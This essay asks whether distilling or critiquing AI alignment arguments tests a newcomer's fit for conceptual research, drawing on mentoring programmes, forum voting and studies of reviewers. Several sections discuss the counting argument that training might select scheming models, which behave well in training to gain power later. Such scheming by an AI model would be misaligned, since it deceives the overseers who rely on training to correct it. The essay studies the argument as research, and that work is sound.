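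The defenders also had trouble restating the other side's argument. Hubinger accused the critics of reasoning that didn't correspond to any well-defined mathematical object. Another commenter pointed out that the post makes a definite claim, namely that SGD doesn't sample uniformly from the functions a network can represent that fit its training data. If each side had taken an ideological Turing test, they might have avoided some of the dispute.

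Waiting for the field to settle the matter before judging the critics would be unwise. One later reader gave the post a "very grudging +9" for the overfitting point, then cut the vote to +1 after Steven Byrnes argued that counting and simplicity are two ways of describing the same thing. A May 2026 post, *counting arguments in ai safety*, was still examining the same pattern of inference.

### The critiques of natural abstractions

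John Wentworth's agenda on natural abstractions drew a different kind of criticism. An abstraction here is a compact summary that keeps the information useful for prediction. Temperature, for example, summarises a gas without recording the motion of each molecule. The natural abstraction hypothesis is that many different cognitive systems will learn to use similar abstractions. If so, researchers may have a better chance of finding human concepts inside an AI system.

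*Natural Abstractions* (2023), by Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner, combines all three kinds of trial writing. It distils Wentworth's agenda into a few key claims, formally proves several theoretical results, and then criticises the agenda's progress, relevance to alignment and research methods. The agenda was hard to pin down because Wentworth had spread his ideas over years of posts. In *Overview of John's writing on natural abstractions*, the critics also explained which posts matter and how they fit together.

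One of their complaints was that several key claims lacked theoretical support. Wentworth basically agreed. He said he had been overexcited when he made one of the claims, and that a connection he had long taken for granted, based on intuitions from physics, was arguably false in general. He rejected another complaint, that his definitions depend on how one divides the world into variables, because he thinks the local and causal structure of the universe strongly favours one way of dividing it. A concession like the first is about the strongest evidence a mentor can get, because it comes from the person who knew the argument best and had the most reason to defend it.

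A joint piece makes it harder to judge each author, but this one includes a note on who did what. Jenner wrote most of the post and worked out the breakdown into key claims. Lang proved one theorem and wrote most of the mathematical formalisation, and Chan proved another theorem. Without the note, a mentor might credit all three with Jenner's skill at finding the structure of a sprawling agenda.

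Nate Soares of MIRI wrote a second critique that year, which he described as rougher than theirs. He found Wentworth's technical ideas "oversold and underwhelming" whenever he looked closely. But he shared the underlying hope and had come to it independently some years earlier.

Richard Ngo linked to both pieces in *AGI safety career advice*. He originally listed natural abstractions among the lines of research he didn't recommend, because he thought their core intuitions had met compelling critiques and no compelling defences. A commenter disputed this by quoting the critics. Chan, Lang and Jenner had called abstractions an important direction for alignment and were glad someone was working on them, and Soares had called Wentworth's vision "a fine dream". The commenter concluded that the agenda's weaknesses lay outside its core intuitions, and that it might even be a better target than average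 for new researchers.

Ngo replied that this was a good point and that he would edit the post. The version on the EA Forum now says that many newcomers overrate these lines of research, and it still lists natural abstractions. He withdrew his claim about what the critiques undermine but kept his low opinion of the agenda. The commenter was right that both critiques mostly argue that Wentworth's results are weaker than advertised, which is compatible with his basic idea being correct. Even an experienced researcher had remembered the critiques as more destructive than they were, so a critique's reputation is not a reliable guide to what it argues.

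*Abstractions are not Natural*, a later post inspired by a conversation among fellows in a programme on the theory of agents, criticises the hypothesis itself. When its author had almost finished, someone pointed out an existing post that covered much of the same ground. The author published anyway because the new post took a slightly different angle. The overlap makes the post less valuable to the field, but it hardly matters for a test of fit, because someone who reaches a known objection without having seen it has shown the same ability as the person who found it first.

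### Objections to using critique as a test

Finding a fault is usually easier than building something without one. Almost any argument about future AI uses a vague term somewhere, and a critic can point this out without having any idea how to do better. A good critique therefore doesn't show that its author could have written the original. ARC's contest for ELK proposals was a harder test, because entrants had to propose something themselves.

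But conceptual researchers spend much of their time finding faults, often in their own ideas, as Christiano, Cotra and Xu did in the ELK report. Critique therefore tests a real part of the job, though it leaves out another. A mentor can make the exercise harder by also asking for the smallest change that would rescue the argument. In the overfitting case, Hubinger's repair was to count programs instead of functions. A critic who suggested that repair, and explained why it still might not save the argument about scheming, would have shown much more than an ability to find faults.

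Critics can also make themselves look good by choosing weak targets. Several defenders of the argument accused Belrose and Pope of attacking a straw man. Belrose thought she had criticised the strongest version, the one about functions, because it was at least clear why someone would expect more functions to be schemers. Hubinger had left room for either reading in an earlier talk. When asked what he meant by the space of models, he said he usually meant either the network's weights or the functions it could compute.

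Some arguments are stated so loosely that critics have to supply the premises themselves. *unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, says they don't lay out their premises clearly and that this makes a reply "inherently difficult". In a trial, the simplest solution is for the mentor to choose the argument, or at least approve the critic's restatement of it before the critique begins. If the critic chooses, the choice is also informative, because picking an argument that able people still believe, and finding its best version, takes some of the same judgement as picking a research question.

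Harsh critics may also seem cleverer than they are. Teresa Amabile tested this in *Brilliant but Cruel* (1983). Her participants read excerpts from real book reviews, some positive and some negative, and rated the reviewers. They judged the negative reviewers to be more intelligent, competent and expert, but less likeable. The effect appeared even when independent judges had rated the content of the positive review as better and more forceful. Amabile thought this helped explain why people who feel intellectually insecure tend to be critical. A newcomer trying to impress a senior researcher has much the same incentive to be critical.

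Amabile's participants read only short excerpts, and the subject was literature, where it is hard to show that a reviewer is wrong. A mentor who knows the argument can check whether an objection works. The bias is probably stronger among forum readers who vote on a critique without following it in detail, though Amabile didn't study a comparable group.

The best protection against strong language is to rewrite the objection in neutral terms and judge what is left. Belrose and Pope say they will "debunk" the counting argument, and claim in their title that it provides "no evidence". One of them later defended the title by saying that it is fine to describe a negligible amount of evidence as none. Without the strong language, their essay still contains the parallel argument, the figures for addition and the experiment with deliberately bad networks. A weaker critique might contain only the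 complaint that Carlsmith's argument is informal, which he had already admitted.

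## Whether clarifying ideas and generating them are the same ability

Distillers and critics of the counting argument both start from something Carlsmith has already written. Conceptual researchers also have to come up with arguments that nobody has written yet. Anyone who recommends the first activity as a test for the second is reasoning roughly as follows:

1. Good conceptual research requires certain abilities, such as noticing a missing step, inventing a useful example and finding a question worth answering.
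2. People use these same abilities when they write a good distillation or critique.
3. So people who have the abilities are more likely than others to write a good one.
4. So a good distillation or critique is evidence that its author could do good conceptual research.

The second premise is the doubtful one. Distillers do have to notice missing steps and invent examples, but they don't have to find the question, because it is already in the source. The conclusion could still be true if people who are good at spotting missing steps also tend to be good at finding questions, since a test of the first ability would then give some evidence of the second.

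An invented example shows how much depends on this. Suppose that 30 out of 100 newcomers clarify ideas well and 20 generate them well:

| | If the abilities are unrelated | If they tend to go together |
|---|---|---|
| Good at both | 6 | 15 |
| Good only at clarifying | 24 | 15 |
| Good only at generating | 14 | 5 |
| Good at neither | 56 | 65 |
| Chance that a good clarifier is also a good generator | 20% | 50% |

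If the abilities are unrelated, the chance that someone generates ideas well stays at 20% however good their distillation is. If the abilities are correlated as in the right-hand column, a good distillation raises that chance to 50% and a bad one lowers it to about 7%.

### Reasons to expect an overlap

Some readers of Wentworth's call for distillers objected to treating distillation as a separate kind of work. One argued that original researchers also start out confused by what they read and gradually become less confused, but may not write up how. Someone who sets out only to explain a paper may also discover that it is wrong, and that discovery is original research. A second reader thought the separation suited mathematics better than conceptual alignment, because a new theorem is a recognisable unit of progress, while people in conceptual alignment make progress by exchanging counterarguments,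 clarifications and retractions.

Chan, Lang and Jenner's critique of natural abstractions fits this view. To explain Wentworth's agenda, they had to break it into key claims, and then they could see which ones lacked theoretical support.

Holden Karnofsky has described how explaining ideas turns into generating them in his own investigations. He writes down an answer long before he feels qualified to, lists its weaknesses, reads about the most important ones, and then revises the answer or switches sides. When he studied whether human life has steadily improved, he started with the familiar view that it has, then tried arguing that hunter-gatherers had got some important things right and that farming had ruined them. He now thinks both versions are wrong. He says about half of these investigations end with him agreeing with conventional wisdom. So a person can go through the whole process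 well without reaching a new conclusion, and a mentor who saw only the final essay would miss most of the evidence of their ability.

Distilling might also help people have ideas later. *the benefits of distillation in research* suggests that researchers make progress by finding a framing that turns a hard problem into one that resembles a solved problem. In its example, someone trying to notice when a neural network meets situations unlike its training could instead try to spot when a matrix that describes the network's internals has changed too much, which brings in quite different mathematics. People who have distilled a lot of work have more framings to try. This is a reason to think that distilling improves researchers, but a test has to reveal what they can do already, and readers of a distillation can't see how many framings its author has picked up.

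An EA Forum commenter, apparently the user grant, makes the stronger claim that good distillers and good researchers need very similar skills, so most people who could become good distillers become researchers instead, for status and impact among other reasons. That would explain why good distillers are scarce. But the job's low status would also explain the scarcity, even if the skills were quite different, so the scarcity is weak evidence that the skills overlap.

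Even tsvibt, who has a low opinion of the existing literature, thinks that generating ideas depends on criticising them. The essay recommends alternating between "babble" (producing ideas freely) and "prune" (cutting the bad ones). Each round of criticism is meant to leave people with better concepts for building the next ideas. If so, someone who can't criticise well won't keep generating good ideas for long, and a bad critique is a worse sign than a bad distillation. But being good at criticism doesn't mean someone can generate ideas, since they may have none of their own to criticise.

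### What distillers and critics are given

A distiller of the counting argument starts with the question of whether training would select a schemer. Someone first had to wonder whether an AI might behave well in training as a way to gain power, and decide that this possibility deserved more attention than many other worries about AI.

The distiller also gets a vocabulary from the original paper. Carlsmith separates systems that want reward for its own sake from systems that seek reward to gain power later. Without that distinction, the argument's premises would be hard to state, because both kinds of system behave alike in training. Such distinctions seem obvious once they have names, so it is difficult to tell from a distillation whether its author could have drawn them.

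Finally, the distiller knows that there is something to find. A chess player solving a puzzle labelled "White to play and win" has a similar advantage, and will keep looking past the point where they would give up in a real game. A distiller stuck on page ten of a well-regarded report can assume that the passage probably makes sense and that another hour will help. A researcher stuck on their own idea has no such assurance, and has to judge whether to continue or drop it.

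Critics get less help, because they don't know in advance that the argument contains a mistake. But if they choose an argument that people already dispute, they know that able readers believe it contains one. A mentor could remove this advantage by sometimes assigning an argument that the mentor considers sound. A newcomer who tries to refute it and explains why they couldn't has shown good judgement, whereas one who objects anyway may have been writing the critique they thought the mentor wanted.

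How much this matters depends on how good the field's existing questions are. tsvibt tells beginners that they "cannot download the answers or the questions" by reading. On that view, a distiller skips the most important part of the work. But if the existing questions are mostly good, plenty of valuable research consists of answering questions that other people posed, and someone who has never found their own could still do it.

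### Yudkowsky's standard

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, proposes a much stricter test in *AGI Ruin* (2022), which gives 43 points on why he expects advanced AI to kill everyone. He says that reading the list and agreeing with it can't make anyone a core alignment researcher, which requires the ability to "spontaneously write it from scratch." He worked out the difficulties without waiting to be persuaded of them, and he finds it hard to expect real alignment work from people who did wait. By this standard, even a flawless distillation of his list wouldn't show that its author could do core alignment research.

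A critique might show that someone can generate ideas. Yudkowsky is sure that some of his analysis in "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities" is mistaken, and he says that noticing and fixing its flaws takes the same ability as writing the list. He distinguishes people who notice problems for themselves from people who need someone else to point them out, and good critics can belong to the first group. But he asks for the flaws to be fixed as well as found, and most critics only try to find them.

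Yudkowsky's evidence that this ability is rare is that apparently nobody else wrote the list during the five or so years he was busy with other things before he published it. But people who could have written it may have disagreed with much of it, thought the points were too well known to be worth listing, or been busy with other research. Yudkowsky considers a different explanation, that somebody had the knowledge but couldn't write it up comprehensibly, though he isn't hopeful that this is true. If it is, a test that depends on clear writing would reject the people he is looking for.

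Nobody can take his test in its original form any more, because newcomers have usually read the list, or something derived from it, before they try any research. A mentor could approximate the test by giving a newcomer a plan for building safe AI, without the published objections, and seeing which objections they find.

The standard may also be too high for a test of fit. Many twentieth-century physicists could not have worked out quantum mechanics or general relativity by themselves, but they did useful work once others had laid the foundations. Founding a field and building on it may take different abilities. Yudkowsky could reply that alignment has no foundations to build on yet, since he thinks the field isn't making real progress and couldn't recognise it if it were. A good distillation should carry little weight for someone who agrees with him, but it can carry more for someone who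 considers work such as the ELK report a foundation, however incomplete.

### Students who are good at courses

Universities have long had a similar problem with doctoral students. Lovitts (2005) points out in *Being a good course-taker is not enough* that departments usually admit students because they have done well in courses, but award the doctorate for an original contribution to knowledge. Professors acknowledge that they can't predict who will make the transition to original research from students' undergraduate records, or even from their first year of graduate school. The paper is theoretical and draws on research about creativity.

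In a follow-up study, *The Transition to Independent Research*, Lovitts (2008) held 14 focus groups with 55 professors from seven departments at each of two American universities. On average, they had been professors for 25 years and had supervised 15 dissertations. She asked them about students who had moved into independent research easily, those who had struggled and those who never managed it.

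She sorted their answers using a theory by the psychologist Robert Sternberg, in which analytical intelligence includes solving problems and judging the quality of ideas, while creative intelligence is the ability to formulate good problems and ideas. Clarifying an argument is closer to analytical intelligence, and generating one is closer to creative intelligence.

The students who struggled generally had strong analytical intelligence, and professors described many of them as very bright, with straight-A averages. A biologist remembered one who worked well when told to do A, B and C but hated being asked what might follow from A, and who dropped out. Students who moved easily into research were "idea factories", and the professors considered the ability to find one's own ideas a "very powerful predictor" of both a good dissertation and later research. An economist described a student with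 unremarkable coursework who came in one day and suggested that a concept from the economist's class could solve a problem in international economics. The economist hadn't known the problem existed, and the specialists in international economics didn't know much about the concept.

These accounts are evidence that people can be good at handling given material without being good at finding their own. But they don't show that the two abilities are completely separate. The professors said that the idea factories could also tell good ideas from bad ones and pick another question when one failed. Students who never made the transition had often failed courses or exams. So analytical ability seems to have been useful, or even necessary up to some level, but not enough.

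There are reasons not to rely too heavily on Lovitts. The professors were recalling students whose careers they already knew about, and may have remembered the successful ones as more creative than they seemed at the time. Lovitts developed her framework after the first three groups, then sorted all the answers into its categories.

Another problem is that every student in these stories had passed selective admissions. When everyone in a group is good at analysis, differences in analytical ability can't explain much of who succeeds. One of the economics departments looked at what predicted the quality of its dissertations. The strongest predictor was the quantitative score on the GRE, a standard admissions test, but it explained very little of the variation. It might have explained more if the department had also admitted people with low scores. People who try distilling an alignment argument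 usually haven't been through such selection, so a mentor could learn more from how clearly they write than these professors learned from their students' grades.

The findings probably carry over to conceptual work to some extent. Lovitts included departments of English and history, where researchers depend on argument more than experiment, and professors in different disciplines mostly made similar comments. But a good distillation requires more than a good exam answer does. A newcomer who only restates Carlsmith's premises resembles the student who could do A, B and C, but one who invents the example of the museum guard and explains where it stops applying has had to decide what comes next.

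### How MATS divides researchers

People who hire and train AI safety researchers make a similar distinction. *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (yams, Jones and colleagues, 2024), a MATS programme report based on 31 interviews with senior researchers, organisation leaders, funders and others, sorts people into three types. "Connectors" (such as Paul Christiano and Evan Hubinger) do original conceptual thinking and use it to decide which research to pursue. "Iterators" are strong at running experiments and learning from the results. "Amplifiers" know enough to be useful as researchers but do best as communicators and managers, and they don't often generate the kind of ideas expected from Connectors.

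A gifted distiller could be a Connector or an Amplifier, and a distillation alone might not show which. Connectors are extremely difficult to identify in advance, according to yams and colleagues. A few of their interviewees thought measures of general intelligence or scores on a programming test would be enough. The most widely accepted method was extended conversation with several experts, usually over weeks. In conversation, an expert can ask for a new idea on the spot, object to it, and see how the person responds.

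These types describe the work people do, which depends on their interests and the available jobs as well as their abilities. Someone with ideas of their own may become an Amplifier because a growing organisation needs a manager. According to yams and colleagues, people's abilities tend to converge with experience, and experienced researchers often don't fit neatly into one type. They also warn that Connectors who never make their theories intelligible to others can face repeated rejection. So even if explaining ideas and generating them are separate abilities, a Connector may need both to succeed.

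In 2024, few organisations were looking for more Connectors, and one interviewee complained that many people's big ideas weren't very good. A later MATS report, based on 23 interviews in the last quarter of 2025, found that organisations still preferred Iterators. But most technical organisations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI systems take over more routine experimental work. If they are right, failing to distinguish Connectors from Amplifiers in a test will do more harm.

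### Ideas on paper and ideas carried out

Asking newcomers for an idea and having experts judge it may not avoid the difficulty, because experts may not be able to judge an idea well until someone has tried it. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, tested this with ideas for research on language models, some by human experts and some by an AI system. Expert reviewers had scored the written ideas in an earlier study. Si and colleagues then randomly assigned 43 of the ideas, 19 human and 24 from the AI, to 43 researchers, who spent an average of 103 hours each carrying them out. The researchers could adjust details of the experiments but not change the basic method. Each wrote a short paper, and 58 reviewers who didn't know where the ideas had come from wrote 181 reviews.

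| Average score (1–10) | Human ideas, on paper | Human ideas, carried out | AI ideas, on paper | AI ideas, carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI's ideas scored higher on every measure before anyone carried them out, and slightly lower afterward, though the differences were no longer statistically significant when Si and colleagues counted each idea once. The AI system used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, so these scores are weak evidence of what newer systems can do.

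The more important result for a test of fit is that an idea's score on paper was mostly only weakly correlated with its score after execution. For the AI's ideas, the correlation on excitement was moderately negative, so the ideas that reviewers found most exciting on paper tended to be rated less exciting than the others after execution. The human ideas kept nearly the same average scores for novelty, excitement and effectiveness, but some could have risen while others fell, so the averages don't show that reviewers had judged each idea correctly.

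The correlations are imprecise because there were few ideas. Different reviewers scored the ideas before and after, so some of the mismatch may come from disagreement between reviewers. Si and colleagues also studied the quality of ideas, not of people, so their results can't show whether good judges of ideas also produce good ones.

Conceptual researchers rarely carry out an idea in this sense. The nearest equivalent is to work out a proposal in detail and then look for a case where it fails, as Christiano, Cotra and Xu did in the ELK report. This may take much less than 100 hours, so a mentor can expect a newcomer to do some of it within a trial. But a conceptual idea may never get a test as decisive as an experiment, so a mistaken first impression could last for years. A mentor would therefore be unwise to judge a newcomer by how exciting an idea sounds in outline.

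### Where the test misleads

A newcomer who is good at both clarifying and generating ideas will usually do well on a distillation or critique, and will deserve the encouragement they get. One who is weak at both will usually do badly. That result is fair evidence of a poor fit for conceptual research, though testing them too early can be unfair because people get better at distilling with practice.

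Newcomers who are good at clarifying ideas but bad at generating them are in a worse position. They write an excellent account of the counting argument, readers praise it, and they take the praise as a reason to spend a year on independent research. They may then find, month after month, that they don't know what to work on. The trial didn't prepare them for this, because someone else had always picked the subject. They could well be valuable as distillers or in the jobs that yams and colleagues describe for Amplifiers, so their mistake is mostly about which job the test showed they were good at.

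People who are good at generating ideas but bad at clarifying them may get discouraged and leave. *Call For Distillers* describes many technical alignment researchers as bad to mediocre at writing up their ideas. A trial based on a polished explanation could have rejected some of them. So a mentor should check whether a confusing writer is thinking clearly. Someone who gives a good answer when asked about a muddled paragraph probably has a writing problem. Someone who instead responds with more ideas they can't explain may be one of the people with big ideas that the interviewee complained about.

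In the hypothetical group of 100 newcomers, the test gives a misleading result for people who are good at either clarifying ideas or generating them, but not both. That is 38 people if the two abilities are unrelated and 20 if they tend to go together.

### Adding an extension

The obvious remedy is to ask for an extension of the argument as well. Suppose that 60% of good generators produce a decent extension, compared with 10% of everyone else, regardless of how well they clarify ideas. Among people who have already written a good distillation, a decent extension then raises the chance that they generate ideas well from 20% to 60% if the two abilities are unrelated, and by slightly less, from 50% to about 86%, if they tend to go together.

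Mentors should ask everyone in the trial for an extension. If they ask only people whose distillation was good, newcomers who are good at generating ideas but bad at clarifying them never get to show it. In the example, these newcomers make up 14 of the 20 good generators if the two abilities are unrelated.

tsvibt suggests a way of getting from a critique to an extension. When a proposal fails, the researcher should draw a very general lesson from it, such as "no alignment proposal can work unless it does X", and then try to refute the lesson. The purpose is to have a bold hypothesis to test, not to become overconfident in it.

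Someone who had just explained the gap in the counting argument could try this. Their general lesson might be that nobody can predict what a process will select by counting the options. But a lottery is a counterexample. If there are a million tickets and only one is mine, I will almost certainly lose, even if someone has rigged the draw to make my ticket ten times as likely as any other. So counting does sometimes work, and the newcomer now has to say when. Suppose that there are *N* schemers for every non-schemer, and that training favours any given non-schemer over any given schemer by a factor of at most *B*. Then:

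odds of a schemer ≥ *N* ÷ *B*

In the lottery, *N* is about a million and *B* is 10, so the odds against me are still about 100,000 to one. In Carlsmith's illustration, *N* is 2¹⁰⁰, but an advantage worth 100 steps of training makes *B* also 2¹⁰⁰, so the count no longer favours schemers. The newcomer has narrowed an overly broad lesson to the claim that a counting argument works only if something limits how strongly training can favour the rarer option. They have also found a question they could work on next, which is whether such a limit exists.

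The algebra is easy, and a specialist may well have made the same point before. Making it is still better evidence that the newcomer can generate ideas than another clear summary would be, because the newcomer chose the lesson, found the counterexample and arrived at a question nobody had given them.

The exercise only works if the mentor doesn't supply the question. A mentor who asks "Have you thought about putting a limit on the bias?" has done the hardest part. tsvibt advises mentors of very motivated people to keep their advice firm but as abstract as possible, like a climbing coach who tells someone to try more varied attempts rather than where to put a foot.

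An extension relies on somebody else's vocabulary and general subject, so a good one doesn't show that its author could choose a research direction without a starting point. Organisations told MATS that even three-month fellowship projects are often too short to distinguish independent researchers from people who work well only under close supervision. So a mentor can conclude very little if a newcomer produces no extension in a week or two. A newcomer who produces a good one without help has done something that many of the straight-A students in Lovitts's interviews found hard.

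## What feedback from readers and mentors can tell the writer

Someone who has finished a distillation or critique is badly placed to judge it. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes a survey of researchers who submitted papers to NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, in 2021. Their median prediction was that a paper had a 70% chance of acceptance, but the conference accepted about 26% of submissions. Researchers who had one paper accepted and another rejected thought the rejected one was better about a third of the time. The committees may have been wrong in some of those cases. Co-authors also disagreed about a third of the time when ranking their joint papers, so even people who know the research thoroughly can differ about how good it is.

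Holden Karnofsky's milestones for newcomers rely partly on the writer's own judgement and partly on other people's responses. Those responses may come from readers who vote or comment, the author of the original argument, or a mentor, and each reacts to something different.

### Votes

Karma on LessWrong is a weighted total of readers' votes. According to a help page by jimrandomh and others, an ordinary vote is worth one point from a new user and two from someone with 1,000 karma. Readers can also cast a strong vote, which is worth 1 point from a newcomer, 6 from someone with 1,000 karma, 10 at 25,000 and 16 at 500,000. The EA Forum has a similar system with a smaller range. In the discussion *Vote power should scale with karma*, a user who thought the gap was too wide said a strong vote there is worth 2 points from newcomers and 8 from people with high karma.

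A LessWrong post with 30 karma may therefore have ordinary upvotes from fifteen established users or strong upvotes from five, so the number of votes is worth checking along with the total. The weighting stops people drawn by a fashionable subject from deciding every score, but it also tilts the total towards the tastes of the most active members, who are probably the most committed to the site's usual views. A newcomer who criticises one of those views can expect a lower score than one who criticises an unpopular view equally well.

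People may vote for a post because they agree with a point, enjoy the prose, or want to support the writer. Posts on subjects everyone has an opinion about tend to collect more votes than posts on difficult ones, and the sites then display high-scoring posts for longer, which brings in more votes. *Improving on the Karma System*, a LessWrong post that argues for replacing karma, calls it "a popularity contest". Voters who don't follow a critique closely may also mistake harshness for intelligence, as Amabile's participants did with book reviews.

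Early votes can influence later ones too. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, measured this on a news site that, according to MIT News, works much like Reddit. Over five months, they randomly gave each of 101,281 new comments an up-vote, a down-vote or no extra vote. Because the assignment was random, a later difference between the groups could not be due to the quality of the comments.

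The up-vote made readers 32% more likely to vote the comment up and raised its final score by 25% on average. The down-vote had no lasting effect. Taylor (2013) explains in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* that some people followed the down-vote while others corrected it, and the two reactions cancelled out in the long run. Herding varied with the topic and with whether the opinions came from friends or enemies.

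An effect of this size could turn a score of 32 into 40, so a newcomer can't infer anything from a difference that small. It couldn't turn a score of 5 into 50, so a difference that large shows that readers liked something about the post, though not what they liked. Herding on LessWrong could be stronger or weaker than on the news site. It might be stronger because an early strong vote can be worth ten points there instead of one. But some users vote towards the total they think a post deserves. In the discussion of *LW Update 2018-07-01* (2018), one of them said they might strongly down-vote a comment with 18 karma to bring it back to 10, if they thought it deserved about 10. If many people voted like that, they would undo much of an early vote's effect.

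A low score is harder to interpret than a high one, because the most likely explanation is that hardly anyone opened the post. Newcomers have no following, few people are interested in a distillation of a hard paper, and a post that gets no votes on its first day soon drops out of sight. So the writer can learn almost nothing about the quality of the piece from a lack of votes.

### Comments

Comments at least show what readers were reacting to. A successful distillation of the counting argument might get comments like "this finally made it click for me", which is decent evidence that the piece was clear. It is weaker evidence that the reader understands the argument, because readers can have the same illusion of explanatory depth as writers, and the weak summary of Carlsmith's argument quoted earlier might have received the same praise. The writer can check by asking the commenter what would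 make the argument fail.

Comments are better evidence of research ability when the piece led someone to do or concede something. A specialist may change their mind, as Richard Ngo partly did over natural abstractions. The source's author may correct the source. Another researcher may build on the piece, for instance by using the distiller's new example to make their own point. These responses require some effort or willingness to admit a mistake, so they are harder to get just by being pleasant to read.

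If a distillation persuades a specialist who had never read Carlsmith's report to worry about scheming, though, most of the credit may belong to Carlsmith. It would be stronger evidence of the distiller's skill if the specialist mentioned something that isn't in the report, such as the museum that hires a night guard. A long comment thread may also be weak evidence, because people like arguing about scheming and only two of eighty comments may be about the post.

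Critical comments are useful even when they're wrong. If three readers attack a claim the writer never made, the passage is probably unclear. How the writer responds to objections to their actual claims is also evidence of their fit for conceptual research. A writer who concedes a good objection and fixes the text has given stronger evidence of fit than a writer who got no objections.

Specialists have little reason to comment on a correct explanation of something they already know, and more reason to comment if it contains a mistake. Their silence is therefore slightly encouraging if they have read the piece, but the writer usually can't tell whether they have.

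### The author of the original argument

An argument's author is the best judge of whether a distillation is faithful to it. Carlsmith could see if a writer had confused his strict and hazy versions of the counting argument, a mistake most forum readers would miss. But an author's approval shows little beyond accuracy, because the author might also approve of a careful paraphrase that adds no new example and doesn't explain where the argument could fail.

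Authors also have an interest in how their arguments are received. They tend to like summaries that make their argument look strong and have every reason to resist critiques, so a writer can expect praise for a sympathetic distillation and irritation at a critique, whatever the quality of the piece. An author's reply is more informative when it goes against that interest, as John Wentworth's concession to his critics did.

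Sometimes an author hasn't decided what they meant, as with Evan Hubinger's two readings of the space of models. A distiller who notices such an ambiguity and asks about it has found something many readers missed. An author's reply of "I hadn't separated those" is better evidence of the distiller's ability than "looks good to me".

Most people who have published well-known arguments get more requests than they can answer, so when one of them doesn't reply, the reason is usually lack of time. The writer can make a reply more likely by asking for less. An author can answer "Which sentence in this paragraph would you change?" in a minute or two, whereas answering "Any thoughts on my essay?" means reading 3,000 words and working out what the writer wants to know. If a short question and one reminder get no answer, the writer has learned nothing about the piece and should ask somebody else.

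### A mentor who sees drafts

Readers see only the finished text, but a mentor who reads the drafts also sees how the writer got there. Imagine that a mentor writes "why does this follow?" beside the fourth step of the counting argument in three newcomers' drafts. The first newcomer adds that schemers are more numerous, which repeats the third step. The second deletes the sentence. The third writes back that it doesn't follow unless training chooses roughly at random, and asks whether Carlsmith defends that assumption anywhere. After two more rounds of comments, the three essays may be equally good and get similar scores from voters, because the mentor has largely told the first two newcomers what to write.

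The mentor should therefore keep a record of who supplied what. The note on contributions in Chan, Lang and Jenner's critique of natural abstractions is a good model for this record, which should list the mentor as a contributor. If the new example and the missing step both came from the mentor, the essay is mainly evidence that the newcomer can take advice.

Mentors, unlike readers, also see a newcomer's questions, which can reveal as much as the drafts. A newcomer who asks "Is this right?" leaves the mentor to work out the answer, while one who asks "Does the argument still work if scheming pays off only some of the time?" has understood the condition in the second premise and is already testing it.

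A mentor can also recognise ability that a piece of writing hides. In *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues quote a mentor who thought one or two scholars were "hidden talents" and that weaknesses such as poor communication were keeping them from being great researchers. If these scholars had posted their work on the forums instead, they might have concluded from a lack of interest that they had nothing to offer.

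A mentor who has read a draft will nearly always say something about it, but may praise the structure and never mention whether the argument works. The writer should notice what is missing and ask about it directly. The writer should also notice whether the mentor offers more time. Rocket and colleagues report a survey in which 95% of mentors said that working with an additional scholar would have taken time away from their own projects. A mentor who volunteers another month of meetings is giving up research, which makes the offer more convincing than a compliment.

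### Why mentors get it wrong

Mentors find it unpleasant to tell someone who has worked hard for two months that they should probably do something else. The mentor feels that discomfort immediately, whereas false encouragement harms the newcomer a year or two later. Newcomers add to the problem by hiding their difficulties from people whose opinion affects their future. MATS noticed this among its scholars and arranged for its coaching staff not to share what they heard with mentors or anyone else who evaluated the scholars.

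Mentors also tend to prefer work that fits their own approach. A careful distillation of the existing literature might please a mentor who thinks the field has made a good start, while tsvibt might see it as practice in deference. MATS cautioned that its mentors' ratings were not comparable with one another, since each mentor had their own standards and priorities. In summer 2023, the mentors' acceptance rates ranged from zero to 31%, though some mentors may have had stronger applicants.

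The third difficulty is that mentors see few cases. The summer 2023 programme had 60 scholars and 15 mentors, an average of four per mentor. If one newcomer in ten goes on to do good conceptual research, a mentor who takes four a year will meet a future success about once every two and a half years. Mentors also rarely find out what became of the people they turned away. Experience under these conditions can make mentors more confident without making their judgments much more accurate.

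### The 94% endorsement

MATS asked the mentors in that programme how strongly they supported each scholar's research continuing. The average rating was 8.1 out of 10, and 94% of scholars got at least 7. A summary generated automatically for the EA Forum says that mentors "strongly endorsed" this 94%, which is more emphatic wording than the survey's.

MATS also reported a Net Promoter Score of 38 for this question. The score is the percentage of people who got a 9 or 10 minus the percentage who got 6 or less. About 6% got 6 or less, so about 44% got a 9 or 10, and the other half got a 7 or 8. If "strongly endorsed" means a 9 or 10, the true figure is about 44%.

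The high marks may have been partly deserved. MATS had admitted only 15% of 461 applicants to the first stage of the programme, and two mentors cut their groups again before the main stage. But in the same evaluation, the organisers thought some scholars were unlikely to do research valuable enough to justify mentoring them, and concluded that MATS could have been more selective, so they evidently didn't treat a 7 as proof of a good fit.

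A scholar who has received one of these endorsements might want to know how much more likely they now are to succeed. There is a limit to how much a favourable verdict can raise that chance, and it depends on how many people get one:

chance of success given an endorsement ≤ chance of success beforehand ÷ share of people endorsed

Suppose 20% of scholars would go on to do good research and mentors endorse every one of them. If mentors endorse 94% of all scholars, an endorsement raises the chance of success from 20% to 20% ÷ 0.94, or about 21%. If mentors miss some of the good researchers, the chance is lower. The same survey could be very informative about the other 6%, who in this example would have no chance of success, though real mentors make mistakes in both directions.

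The next group of scholars also averaged 8.1 out of 10, but MATS had added more specific questions. Rocket and colleagues report that mentors thought 77% of the 56 scholars could write a first-author paper for a top conference, 41% could get a job offer from the safety team of an AI laboratory, and 16% could found a new AI safety research organisation. By the same calculation, a scholar with a 20% chance of success could have a chance of at most 49% after a "yes" to the job question, assuming the mentors are right. The mentors were estimating what scholars could do, and MATS had not yet seen what the scholars did. But the mentors' answers to this question at least distinguish some scholars from others, which the general endorsement barely did.

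### How far experts agree

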